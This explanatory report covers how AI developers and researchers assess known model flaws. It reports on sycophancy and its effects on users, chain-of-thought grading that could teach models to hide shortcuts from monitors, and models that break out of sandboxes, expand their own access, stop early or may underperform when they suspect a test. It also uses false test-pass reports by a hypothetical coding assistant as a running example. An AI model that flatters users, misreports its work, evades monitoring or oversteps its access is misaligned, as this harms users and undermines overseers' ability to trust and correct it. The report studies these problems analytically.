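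This pattern makes simple extrapolation unreliable. If every round trip had done as much damage as the first, Gemini would have kept about 72% of the content after ten trips, but it kept 81%. This may be because easy documents stay intact, while those that fail early have less content left to lose.

A short test can also rank models wrongly. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after two edits, but after 20 edits GPT-5 had fallen to 48% and Kimi to 64%. Document length mattered more as the number of edits grew. For GPT-5.4, every additional 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words) lowered the score by about 0.7% after two edits and 3.6% after 20.

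The coding assistant's vendor could point out that Python was the exception, since 17 of the 19 models returned Python code without loss. Laban and colleagues found that models generally did better in programming than in prose, so a flaw in document editing may be tolerable in one field and unacceptable in another. The best model met the researchers' standard of at least 98% after 20 edits in only 11 of the 52 fields.

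The test probably overstates the damage in an office where people read the documents between edits, although someone who delegates editing because they lack the time or expertise is also unlikely to check every line. It may also understate what a well-designed agent can do. Four models did slightly worse when given basic tools for reading files and running code, but commercial agents have more elaborate tools. OpenAI's models have also improved quickly, from 15% to 72% in the 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4.

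### Flattering chatbots

Chatbots often agree with users or praise their actions too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. One flattering reply rarely does visible harm, but a person may ask the same chatbot for advice every week.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people each talked with a chatbot for eight turns about a real conflict from their past. On a seven-point scale, those who got a flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point (25%) more "in the right" than those who got a critical one. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger when participants imagined themselves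 in somebody else's conflict.

These effects are sizeable for one conversation, but the comparison probably overstates the effect of flattery. The other chatbot disapproved of what the participant had done, so some of the difference may come from its criticism. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The study also measured people's intentions right after the conversation, so it doesn't show whether the effect lasted or whether anyone failed to apologise in real life.

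In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. They assigned participants to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations where the user might be making a mistake, so that flattery could do harm.

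The flattering and neutral groups differed in two main ways. People with the flattering chatbot were almost as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family, and the gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group on a seven-point scale. They were also less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 points compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

Both effects were small, at about 0.2 standard deviations. If satisfaction follows a bell curve, a random person from the flattering group would have about a 56% chance of being less satisfied than a random person from the neutral group. If the groups did not differ, the chance would be 50%. The researchers had planned to examine satisfaction, but only as an exploratory measure, so other researchers should replicate the result before anyone relies on it.

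Many of the feared effects did not appear. Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant difference in how much time people spent with others, how understood they felt by others, or how willing they were to admit they might be wrong. The flattering chatbot affected people's mood no differently than the other chatbots did. The effects were not concentrated among people with few social ties.

The study is also weak evidence that harm builds up. The preference for the chatbot's advice appeared early and persisted, and most measures taken after each conversation stayed level or fell slightly. Only the feeling of being understood by the chatbot grew over the three weeks, and it grew faster among people who used the flattering chatbot. Nobody knows whether these effects would increase, level off or fade over a year.

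A small average effect can still harm many people, so a developer shouldn't call an effect harmless just because the average user would barely notice it. Suppose a chatbot lowers everyone's satisfaction by 0.2 standard deviations, and that people more than two standard deviations below the original average are in serious difficulty. If satisfaction follows a bell curve, the share in difficulty would rise from 2.3% to 3.6%, or about 1.3 million more people among 100 million users. The calculation assumes that the effect is the same for everyone, including people already near the threshold, which a study that measures only averages can't show.

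### How long the effects last

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI in which 981 participants sent more than 300,000 messages. The researchers varied whether participants used text or voice and what they talked about, then measured loneliness, time spent with others, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

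The topic of conversation made only modest differences. Compared with open-ended conversations, personal ones slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce dependence. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent, and socialised less. Heavy use may not have caused these problems, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and lonely people may have used it more. The trial can't show how participants would have fared without a chatbot, because everyone had one.

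*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports that people who stopped using AI for two weeks became less lonely, and that the improvement was still present two weeks after the trial ended. They also kept using AI less once they were free to return to it, which may be why the improvement lasted. Differences in how competent and independent people felt were not significant when the trial ended but appeared two weeks later, so a company that stopped measuring at the end of the trial would have missed them.

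That experiment compared AI use with no AI use, so it is more relevant to withdrawing a chatbot than to making it less flattering. The flattery study did not find an effect on mood, but it compared chatbots with one another, so the two results do not conflict.

Conversations with AI can also have lasting good effects. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested, in an experiment with 400 people, whether reflective conversations with an AI could make people more aware of the limits of their knowledge. The conversations had a moderate effect that was just as large 14 days later. A developer therefore can't assume that a conversation's influence wears off within days, though a harmful influence might not last as long as a helpful one.

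### A model of delusional spiralling

Some users have become certain of outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a mathematical model of how flattery could cause this. A simulated user starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one. Each round of conversation has four steps:

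- The user states an opinion. If she is 70% sure of a claim, she has a 70% chance of stating it.
- The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of supporting the true claim.
- The chatbot mentions one of them. An impartial reply picks at random and reports it truthfully. A flattering reply gives whatever best supports the user's opinion, even if the chatbot has to make it up.
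- The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

The first reply can raise the user's confidence in the false claim only from 50% to 60%. But each reply supporting the claim multiplies its odds in her mind by 1.5, so once she has heard 12 more replies for the false claim than for the true one, she is over 99% sure of it. The flattery also reinforces itself, because the more she believes the false claim, the more often she states it and hears it confirmed.

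The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of flattery and counted how many users became at least 99% sure of the false claim. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It was significantly more common even when only 10% of replies were flattering, and it happened to half of users when every reply was flattering. A chatbot that made up evidence at random, without regard to the user's opinion, did less damage.

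Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. Stopping the chatbot from saying anything false reduced the problem but did not end it, because the chatbot could still choose true facts that suited the user. They also tried warning users that the chatbot might flatter them. Warned users did much better, especially against a chatbot that flattered most of the time, since they noticed the pattern and stopped trusting it. Milder flattery was harder to detect and could still mislead them. With both remedies in place, spirals were still more common than with an impartial chatbot if at least 20% of replies were flattering.

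A developer that has stopped its chatbot from inventing facts or added a warning therefore can't assume that it has fixed flattery. But the model does not estimate how many real people will be deluded. The researchers chose its parameters arbitrarily from values they considered plausible, and they tested no human users. The simulated user also hears only from the chatbot, while a real user can ask a friend, look something up, or ignore what the chatbot says.

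*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) provides some evidence from people for one part of the model, the selective use of true information. Participants tried to work out a hidden rule for number sequences, using examples supplied by an AI. Those who used an ordinary GPT model became more confident by an average of 5.4 points over three rounds. Another group saw random sequences that fitted the true rule, which exposed them to numbers their own theory had not predicted. The flattering examples could all be correct and still keep people from discovering that their theory was wrong. However, a number puzzle is very different from a delusion, and the rise in confidence was small.

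### Traits passed from one model to another

Developers often train one model on text that another model has written, so a flaw may outlast the system it first appeared in. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that the new model can pick up traits that the text never mentions, an effect they called subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the method used by Cloud and colleagues. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to have a trait, such as an obsession with cats, then give it an unrelated task, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. They train a "student" model on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes enthusiastically names the cat. Cloud and colleagues reported that harmful tendencies could pass between models in the same way.

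Cloud and colleagues did not observe the effect when the teacher and student had different base models, the versions from which developers start further training. The effect is therefore more of a concern for a company that uses one of its models to train a closely related one than for companies that train on text from a competitor's model.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B. Schrodi and colleagues later found it in Google's Gemma 3 4B. But the 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a training method that saves computing power by adjusting a small set of added numbers and leaving the original model unchanged. If that is right, companies that train their models in other ways may face little risk from it. Outsiders can't easily check this for OpenAI's models, because the company does not publish the details of its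 fine-tuning service.

These experiments show a trait passing from one model to another, but they don't show that it grows stronger with each generation. They also give little evidence about a habit of misreporting work. If the coding assistant's vendor used old sessions to train a new version, it should remove the false reports first, then test the new version directly in case removing them was not enough.

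User ratings may be a more ordinary way for a flaw to pass from one model to the next, because developers train models to give answers that people rate highly. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants judged flattering replies to be 9% to 15% better in quality and were 13% more likely to want to use the flattering chatbot again. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, 54.6% chose the flattering one. Cheng and colleagues suggest that training on such preferences could make each model more flattering than the last. Their experiments did not test this, though OpenAI did withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it was too flattering.

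### When correction can keep up

In *low stakes alignment* (2021), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if any small number of decisions matters very little, so that people care only about an AI system's average behaviour over a long time. The system may make mistakes when it meets something new, but developers can collect data on them and retrain it before the mistakes add up to anything serious.

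Christiano's formal version uses three quantities. T is the total number of decisions, ρ is the most harm that any single decision can do, and k is the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on the results. The goal is for the total loss, compared with a system that behaves as intended, to be at most proportional to

ρk√T.

Because of the square root, 100 times as many decisions would allow only 10 times the total loss, so the average loss allowed per decision would fall to a tenth. The guarantee is useful only if ρk, the damage the system can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. Christiano notes that the mathematics behind it has not been proved for neural networks, though he expects something similar to hold.

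The coding assistant's vendor could use this to judge whether it can leave the flaw for the next routine update. If the assistant handles 4 million sessions a day and takes 30 days to retrain, k is 120 million sessions. Under the earlier assumptions, 3,000 uncaught false reports would reach customers during those 30 days and waste 30,000 hours of work. At 4,000 sessions a day, the same delay would waste only 30 hours and might well count as low-stakes.

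Whether a setting is low-stakes depends on ρ, the harm of the worst false report, rather than the harm of a typical one. If a single untested change could destroy a customer's only copy of its records, the setting is not low-stakes. The rare, severe losses in the document-editing experiment are another reason to consider the worst case, although keeping the original copy of each document would make most of them easy to reverse.

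Retraining also depends on the developer recognising the harm. Christiano warns that a situation can deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces each of which humans cannot understand", even if no single decision is important. Customers who never learn that a test did not run can't supply the data that would correct the assistant. Flattery is a worse problem because users reward it, so retraining on their ratings may make the assistant more flattering.

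Slow harms also make k longer, because a developer can't retrain a chatbot on harm that has not yet appeared. Some of the differences in the deactivation experiment took a month to show up. If a harm takes a year, monthly retraining will not prevent it, and by then the developer may have carried the same flaw into several newer models.

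## Developers' own tests of whether a known flaw matters

Developers seldom publish their reasons for tolerating a fault in a released model. OpenAI and Anthropic did so in 2026, after each found mistakes in how it had trained its models. Both argued that the mistakes probably posed little danger, and outside researchers could examine at least part of the evidence.

### OpenAI's accidental grading of written reasoning

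"Thinking" models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read this text, or have other programs read it, to catch a model that is about to do something wrong. The hypothetical coding assistant's reasoning might show, for instance, that it skipped the tests it then reported as passed.

A model's written reasoning is a useful warning only if training has not rewarded the model for making it look good. In reinforcement learning, a grader, often another language model, scores the model's attempts at many tasks, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader sees only the model's answers and actions, innocent-looking reasoning does not raise the score. If it also sees the reasoning, it may give a lower score to an attempt whose reasoning mentions a shortcut, and training could then teach the model to stop mentioning shortcuts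 while still taking them.

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that graders had received the reasoning of several released models during parts of their training. It found the mistake by building a system to detect this automatically and running it on past training runs. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, assessed an early draft of OpenAI's post. According to its *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

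OpenAI looked for damage in several ways:

- It compared the scores of graders that could see the reasoning with the scores of graders that could not, and found no easily measured difference.
- It tracked a "monitorability score", an existing measure of how much a reader can learn about a model's behaviour from its reasoning. The score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.
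- It described experiments in which various amounts of training on the reasoning failed to change various properties of that reasoning. All but one of them graded the reasoning in more samples than the mistake had affected in any released model.

OpenAI concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have had a substantial effect. The evidence supports this conclusion better than the stronger claim that the mistake had no effect.

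### Where Redwood agreed and where it had doubts

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI. Its reviewer estimated that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern that news of the mistake would otherwise have raised about deploying these models. The comparisons made it very hard to believe that access to the reasoning had a huge and obvious effect, which had been plausible before.

The tests were less informative about small effects. Two graders that can't see the reasoning will still sometimes disagree if their instructions are worded differently. If they disagree 3% of the time, OpenAI's comparison could easily miss a further 1% of disagreement caused by access to the reasoning. Even 1% might matter because models go through so much training. The reviewer guessed that the full training run could have involved ten trillion tokens. If the grader handled 1.5% of them and the reasoning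 changed its score 1% of the time, the mistake would have affected 1.5 billion tokens.

The reviewer also described a worse possibility. Suppose the model's reasoning mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those attempts. That would be about 1 in 67,000 of all attempts (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently from a multiplication error). The model could learn to leave out these remarks without changing its monitorability score. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that the mistake had suppressed this sort of evidence. OpenAI's staff thought the scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons.

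OpenAI's experiments don't settle this question, because they examined other features of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded. Training may change some features much faster than others. Redwood Research asked for similar experiments on rare mentions of bad intentions.

Even if the remarks had disappeared, the model's reasoning would probably still show when it was trying to take a damaging action. The main loss would be early evidence about the model's tendencies, and later models trained on its outputs could inherit the problem. The review adds that ordinary training may make reasoning less informative anyway, perhaps by more than this mistake did. A fault can therefore be a small part of a serious problem, most of which would remain after the fault was fixed.

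How convincing the case is also depends on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. The reviewer found it very reasonable if the unpublished facts supported it, somewhat weaker if those facts were ignored, and not at all convincing if OpenAI had picked its facts to persuade. The number an outsider would most need is the amount of reinforcement learning OpenAI used, which it treats as a trade secret. But the review did improve the evidence, because OpenAI answered the reviewer's most important questions by adding information to the post before publication.

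### How to show that an effect is small

The coding assistant's vendor could face the same difficulty. Suppose it finds a mistake in the training of its latest version and wants to know whether it made false reports more common. It tests the old and new versions for 10,000 sessions each and finds five false reports in each. With so few failures, chance could hide a large difference, and the vendor might wrongly conclude that nothing has changed. The 95% upper bound on the increase is about 5 per 10,000 sessions, which would double the old rate.

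A test's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If the new version really made false reports twice as often, this test would have only about a 25% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. For an 80% chance, the vendor would need to test about 47,000 sessions of each version.

An ordinary significance test assumes there is no difference and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. A small test rarely yields enough data to do so, so a company that hopes to find no effect has a reason to test as little as possible. Equivalence tests remove this incentive because they assume the difference is too large to accept, and the company has to produce enough evidence to reject that assumption.

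A company that cares only about whether a flaw got worse can use a one-sided version, called a non-inferiority test. Before collecting any data, it sets a margin Δ, the largest increase it would tolerate. It then measures the difference d between the two failure rates and the standard error SE, which shows how much d would vary by chance. It can claim with 95% confidence that the increase is smaller than the margin if

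d + 1.645 × SE < Δ.

Suppose the vendor sets Δ at 2.5 per 10,000 sessions, half the old rate. With five false reports in each set of 10,000 sessions, the left side comes to about 5.2 per 10,000, which is above Δ and fails the test. With fifty in each set of 100,000, it comes to about 1.6 per 10,000, which passes. The observed rates are the same in both cases, but only the larger sample shows that the increase is tolerable.

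The vendor has to set the margin in advance. Otherwise, it could calculate 1.6 and then declare anything below 2 acceptable. It should also base the margin on harm rather than on convenience for testing. At 4 million sessions a day, an increase of 2.5 per 10,000 would mean 1,000 extra false reports a day, which may be too many.

Redwood Research raised the same kind of question about OpenAI's models. Its reviewer wanted to know how much training pressure it takes to damage a model's reasoning, and to compare that with the most pressure the mistake could have applied. Nobody knows how much pressure it takes to cause the kinds of damage that worried the reviewer. OpenAI could put an upper limit on the effect it measured, but without a defensible margin it could not show that every effect below that limit was harmless.

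### The same fault at Anthropic

Anthropic had disclosed a similar mistake a month before OpenAI. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that a technical error gave the code that assigned rewards access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. The error occurred only in office work, tasks on a computer's graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. It also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasoned.

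Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* objects mainly to the error being repeated. An earlier error had exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning to graders in far fewer episodes, mostly near the end of its training. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed its development process then to prevent any recurrence. Graders had also seen the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid this.

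Redwood Research thinks that inspecting 100 random samples of what the graders received would probably have caught the larger error. If the error affected 8% of the samples, the chance of finding at least one would be

1 − 0.92^100 ≈ 99.98%.

The inspector would have to know that graders should not see the reasoning, and the samples would have to be representative. The same inspection would have had at most a 1% chance of catching the earlier error, which affected fewer than 1 in 10,000 samples. Redwood guesses that noticing the larger error would have taken a few hours, and that building a reasonably reliable checking process would have taken one person about two weeks. It admits that it is speculating about what happened inside the company.

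Redwood concedes that Anthropic's risk assessment relied little on the model's written reasoning, so a fault in that reasoning did not undermine the assessment's main conclusions. Redwood also expects Anthropic to be more careful with the central parts of its safety work. Even so, a company that assesses each error separately can find every one harmless and miss that together they show its process lets errors through, and other errors that nobody has found may be worse.

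The article also congratulated OpenAI on apparently having avoided this mistake. OpenAI's disclosure followed soon afterwards. OpenAI had lacked a tool that could find the fault and had not knowingly hidden it.

### Would the model attempt harm, and would it succeed?

The exposed reasoning was one of several errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security that Anthropic acknowledged in the April risk assessment. Anthropic did not believe the errors posed significant safety risks "for a model at this capability level", but warned that the same standard of care would not be enough for more capable models. It rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

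The assessment considers only whether the model, acting on its own inside an organisation, could tamper with systems or decisions in a way that made a later disaster more likely, for example by altering the results of safety research. It excludes deliberate misuse by people and honest mistakes, such as when a coding assistant mistakenly reports that it has run a test. Anthropic also set aside the risk from customers' use, because it had released Mythos Preview only to a small group of them.

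Within this scope, the argument has two parts. To do harm, the model must attempt it and the attempt must succeed, so

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt).

Anthropic pointed out that earlier models had shown no sign of pursuing hidden goals after release. It gave this less weight than before because Mythos Preview was a bigger advance on its predecessor than earlier models had been on theirs. Anthropic also tested the system that monitored training for bad behaviour. The system reliably flagged all the datasets known to cause wider misbehaviour and about 90% of the tested "reward hacks", which are ways of earning a high score without doing the task properly. Before training, Anthropic had screened the tasks and fixed many faulty ones, but it had not measured how well the screening worked and knew that some bad tasks had got through.

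Anthropic also tested whether the model could carry out a secret task alongside its assigned one. In SHADE-Arena, one set of these tests, the success rate on runs with long written reasoning rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8%. Anthropic considered this low in absolute terms, and took the model's difficulty keeping secrets as a reason to think its other tests would have exposed a hidden goal.

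On the second part, the company relied on monitoring, isolated test environments, review of code changes, and security for the model's weights. Limits on the model's access were not enough on their own because staff used Mythos Preview widely as an autonomous agent. It had no permission to manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions under consideration.

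A two-part argument can establish a low risk from two fairly modest claims. If the chance of an attempt is 1 in 100 and the chance that it succeeds is also 1 in 100, the chance of harm is 1 in 10,000. But a fault that makes each of those chances ten times higher raises the chance of harm a hundredfold, to 1 in 100. Misleading reasoning could weaken both parts of the argument, because developers may use a model's reasoning both to learn what it tends to do and to detect harmful behavior as it happens. Anthropic's limited reliance on that evidence is therefore important to its case.

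The record is weakest on what Anthropic knew before it first gave the model to its staff. During early internal use, the model sometimes took actions such as expanding its own access or destroying things to get around an obstacle. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not been aware of this level of risk when that use began. The most worrying behaviour appeared in complex real work, not in Anthropic's test suite. Anthropic added training tasks that penalised such actions, and made them unlike its tests so that a better score would not merely reflect practice.

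### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's judgement applied only to models at that capability level, so the company had to make a new one as its models improved. In June it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Two days later it corrected the alignment risk in the summary of their *System Card* (2026) from "low" to "very low".

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, compares the model with Fable 5, which Anthropic had rated as very low risk. Anthropic found Opus 5 no more capable overall and saw no new cause for concern about its alignment. This comparison is a reasonable way to avoid repeating a long assessment, but any mistake in the rating of Fable 5 would carry over to Opus 5.

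Anthropic raised its rating of alignment risk from very low to low in its August 2026 Risk Report. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, gives the same rating. In April, Anthropic had written that it would need to make faster progress on safeguards to keep risks low.

It is hard to know how much the risk rose, because the labels are not defined by how likely harm is. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively accepted the "low" rating for the next model but called such judgements "vibes", because in his view Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides how it feels about them. He thought this usually led to good decisions. But outsiders have little to check, because two people could accept every measurement and still choose different labels.

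### A model that stops too early

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model, in November 2026, after its own tests had shown that the model often stopped before finishing work it could have done. *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), a Russian news report on Anthropic's response to complaints about unfinished tasks, gives figures from the system card. On open-ended research tasks, Mythos 5.2 stopped without running an experiment in 63% of medium-difficulty sessions. In repeated programming tests, it left feasible work unfinished in 6% to 13% of medium- and high-difficulty sessions, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1.

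Further tests showed that different instructions or changes to the software that manages the agent could make early stopping less common. This is relevant to the decision to release the model, but it matters most to customers who know about the problem and can make those changes. Anthropic's "low" risk rating is of little use in judging this flaw, because it concerns unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations.

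Early stopping is probably less harmful than a false report if the customer can see that the work is unfinished, but it is the same problem if the model reports the work as complete. The programming figures don't show how often this happened.

Returning to the previous model would not clearly be better either. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 test scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate the model. Most of the tasks could be solved only by breaking out. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.1. A customer who returned to version 5.1 might get more finished work, but from a model more likely to ignore its limits.

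Early stopping can also make other test results look better than they should. A session in which the model never starts the research provides little evidence about misconduct during research. If 63 of 100 sessions end that way and the other 37 show no misconduct, only those 37 are useful. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the rate of misconduct in sessions where the model does the work is then about 8%, not the 3% calculated from all 100 sessions.

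### When a model suspects a test

In the sandbox scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 used outside credentials or files 3.3% of the time. If each model faced 1,800 independent scenarios, the 95% upper bound on how much worse Mythos 5.2 could be is about 0.8 percentage points. A developer could therefore claim that Mythos 5.2 was no worse than Opus 5.5 on this test if it had set a margin of one point in advance, but not if it had set a margin of half a point.

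More scenarios would narrow that range, but if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test, they would only give a more precise estimate of how it behaves in tests. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic said this made their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Anthropic also looked for signs that the model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of its behavioural tests, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that an internal sign of test awareness seemed connected to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared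 with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

These figures do not show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of the effect's direction or size, and finds its account of how often awareness occurs confusing. Awareness would not weaken the evidence if the model behaved the same way regardless, as Anthropic asks Claude to do in the document that sets out Claude's intended character.

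A simple calculation shows why the size of the effect matters. Let a be the share of test sessions in which the model treats the situation as a test. The measured failure rate is then

a × (rate when aware) + (1 − a) × (rate when unaware).

Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 43% of test runs and never fails in those runs. If the measured failure rate is 3%, the rate in the remaining runs must be 3%/0.57, or about 5.3%. If the model is never suspicious in real use, and its tasks there are otherwise similar, the test has understated the failure rate by a little under half. The error could be much larger if the model is most suspicious in the situations where it would otherwise misbehave. The test could also overstate the failure rate, because a model that thinks a situation is an exercise may be more willing to break a rule.

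Anthropic had faced a version of this problem in April. Mythos Preview could probably tell that the secret tasks were tests, so Anthropic could not rule out that it had deliberately done badly. The company had tried improving the instructions and testing a variant trained to comply with harmful requests, and neither significantly raised the success rate. These checks made some explanations for a low score less likely, but they could not show how the model would behave if it had something of its own to hide.

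A developer could learn more by running matched versions of a task, some with obvious signs of a test and some without, and comparing the failure rates. If the rates were equal within a margin set in advance, test awareness would be less of a concern, although a model might still detect signs that the developer had failed to remove. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also drew on monitoring during training, outside testers, study of the model's internal workings, and transcripts of its use inside the company, which have the advantage of recording real work.

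## Measurements of harm in deployed systems

Records of real use avoid one of the main doubts about developers' tests, which is that a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. OpenAI and Anthropic have both searched such records for conversations that might go badly for the user. But a record covers only the conversation, and much of the harm would happen afterwards.

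### Signs of crisis among ChatGPT users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of users who show signs of each of three problems when they talk to ChatGPT. The Decoder converted these shares into numbers of people, based on the roughly 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

| Signs in conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
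|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people show signs of more than one problem, so adding the rows would count them more than once. The two suicide figures also use different criteria. The share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

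The weekly figures don't show how many people are affected in a year. If the same 560,000 people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, the yearly total would also be 560,000. If they were different people each week, it would be about 29 million.

The first two rows count people in distress, whether or not ChatGPT contributed to it. They include people who were already ill and people whom the chatbot persuaded to see a doctor. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) cites a government study in which 18.1% of adolescents aged 13 to 17 had a major depressive episode in 2023, and 40% of those received no treatment. With distress this common, many users would show signs of it even if ChatGPT were harmless.

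OpenAI warns that small differences in method can greatly change its estimates because the conversations are rare. For example, suppose 700 of every million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A classifier that detects 90% of them, and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of everyone else, would flag 630 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. The company would report a rate of 0.16%, more than twice the true rate of 0.07%.

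A company that knows how often its classifier makes each kind of mistake can correct for this:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate).

But the company needs to know the false-positive rate very precisely. If it assumed a rate of 0.08% when the true rate was 0.1%, its corrected estimate would be 0.09% instead of 0.07%.

### OpenAI's claimed improvement

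OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025. It estimated that, in real use, the updated model gave 65% fewer responses that fell short of its standards in difficult mental-health conversations, and about 80% fewer in conversations showing emotional reliance, than the 15 August version of GPT-5. OpenAI also reported a 65% reduction in such responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm, but it was adding other safeguards during the same period, so the new model may not account for all of that reduction.

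OpenAI's post gives these reductions without the rates behind them, and the number of people still receiving poor responses depends on those rates. If 10% of the 1.2 million people who showed signs of suicidal planning each week had received a poor response, a 65% cut would lower the number from 120,000 to 42,000. If 1% had, it would fall from 12,000 to 4,200.

The update did even better on some of OpenAI's own tests. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the share of acceptable responses rose from 27.3% to 92.6% on mental health and from 50.7% to 97.6% on emotional reliance, so failures fell by 90% and 95%. OpenAI built these tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly, which favours a new model because even one that is no better overall will tend to fail in different conversations. OpenAI also used the same guides to train the model and to define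 a good response.

In a more independent check, mental-health clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations. They found that the new model gave 39% fewer undesirable responses on mental health, 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. However, the clinicians agreed with one another on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. They also judged only the model's responses and had no information about what happened to the users.

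OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported over 900 million weekly users but did not update the shares. If the shares had stayed the same, about 630,000 people a week would have shown signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.35 million signs of suicidal planning.

In October 2026, Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reported that OpenAI's newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. These rates are per response, so if 1% of responses break the policies and failures are independent, a conversation with 50 responses has about a 40% chance of containing at least one failure. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower that chance. OpenAI also makes its simulated users harder to handle than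 most real ones.

### Distorted beliefs in Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. It looked for "disempowerment", which it defines as having false beliefs, making value judgements that are not truly one's own, or acting against one's values.

A transcript rarely reveals a person's real values, so the researchers mainly measured whether a conversation could have these effects. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. A conversation in which Claude confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot would be rated severe.

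Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential was less common for value judgements and for actions, but both rates were above 1 in 10,000. The researchers calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

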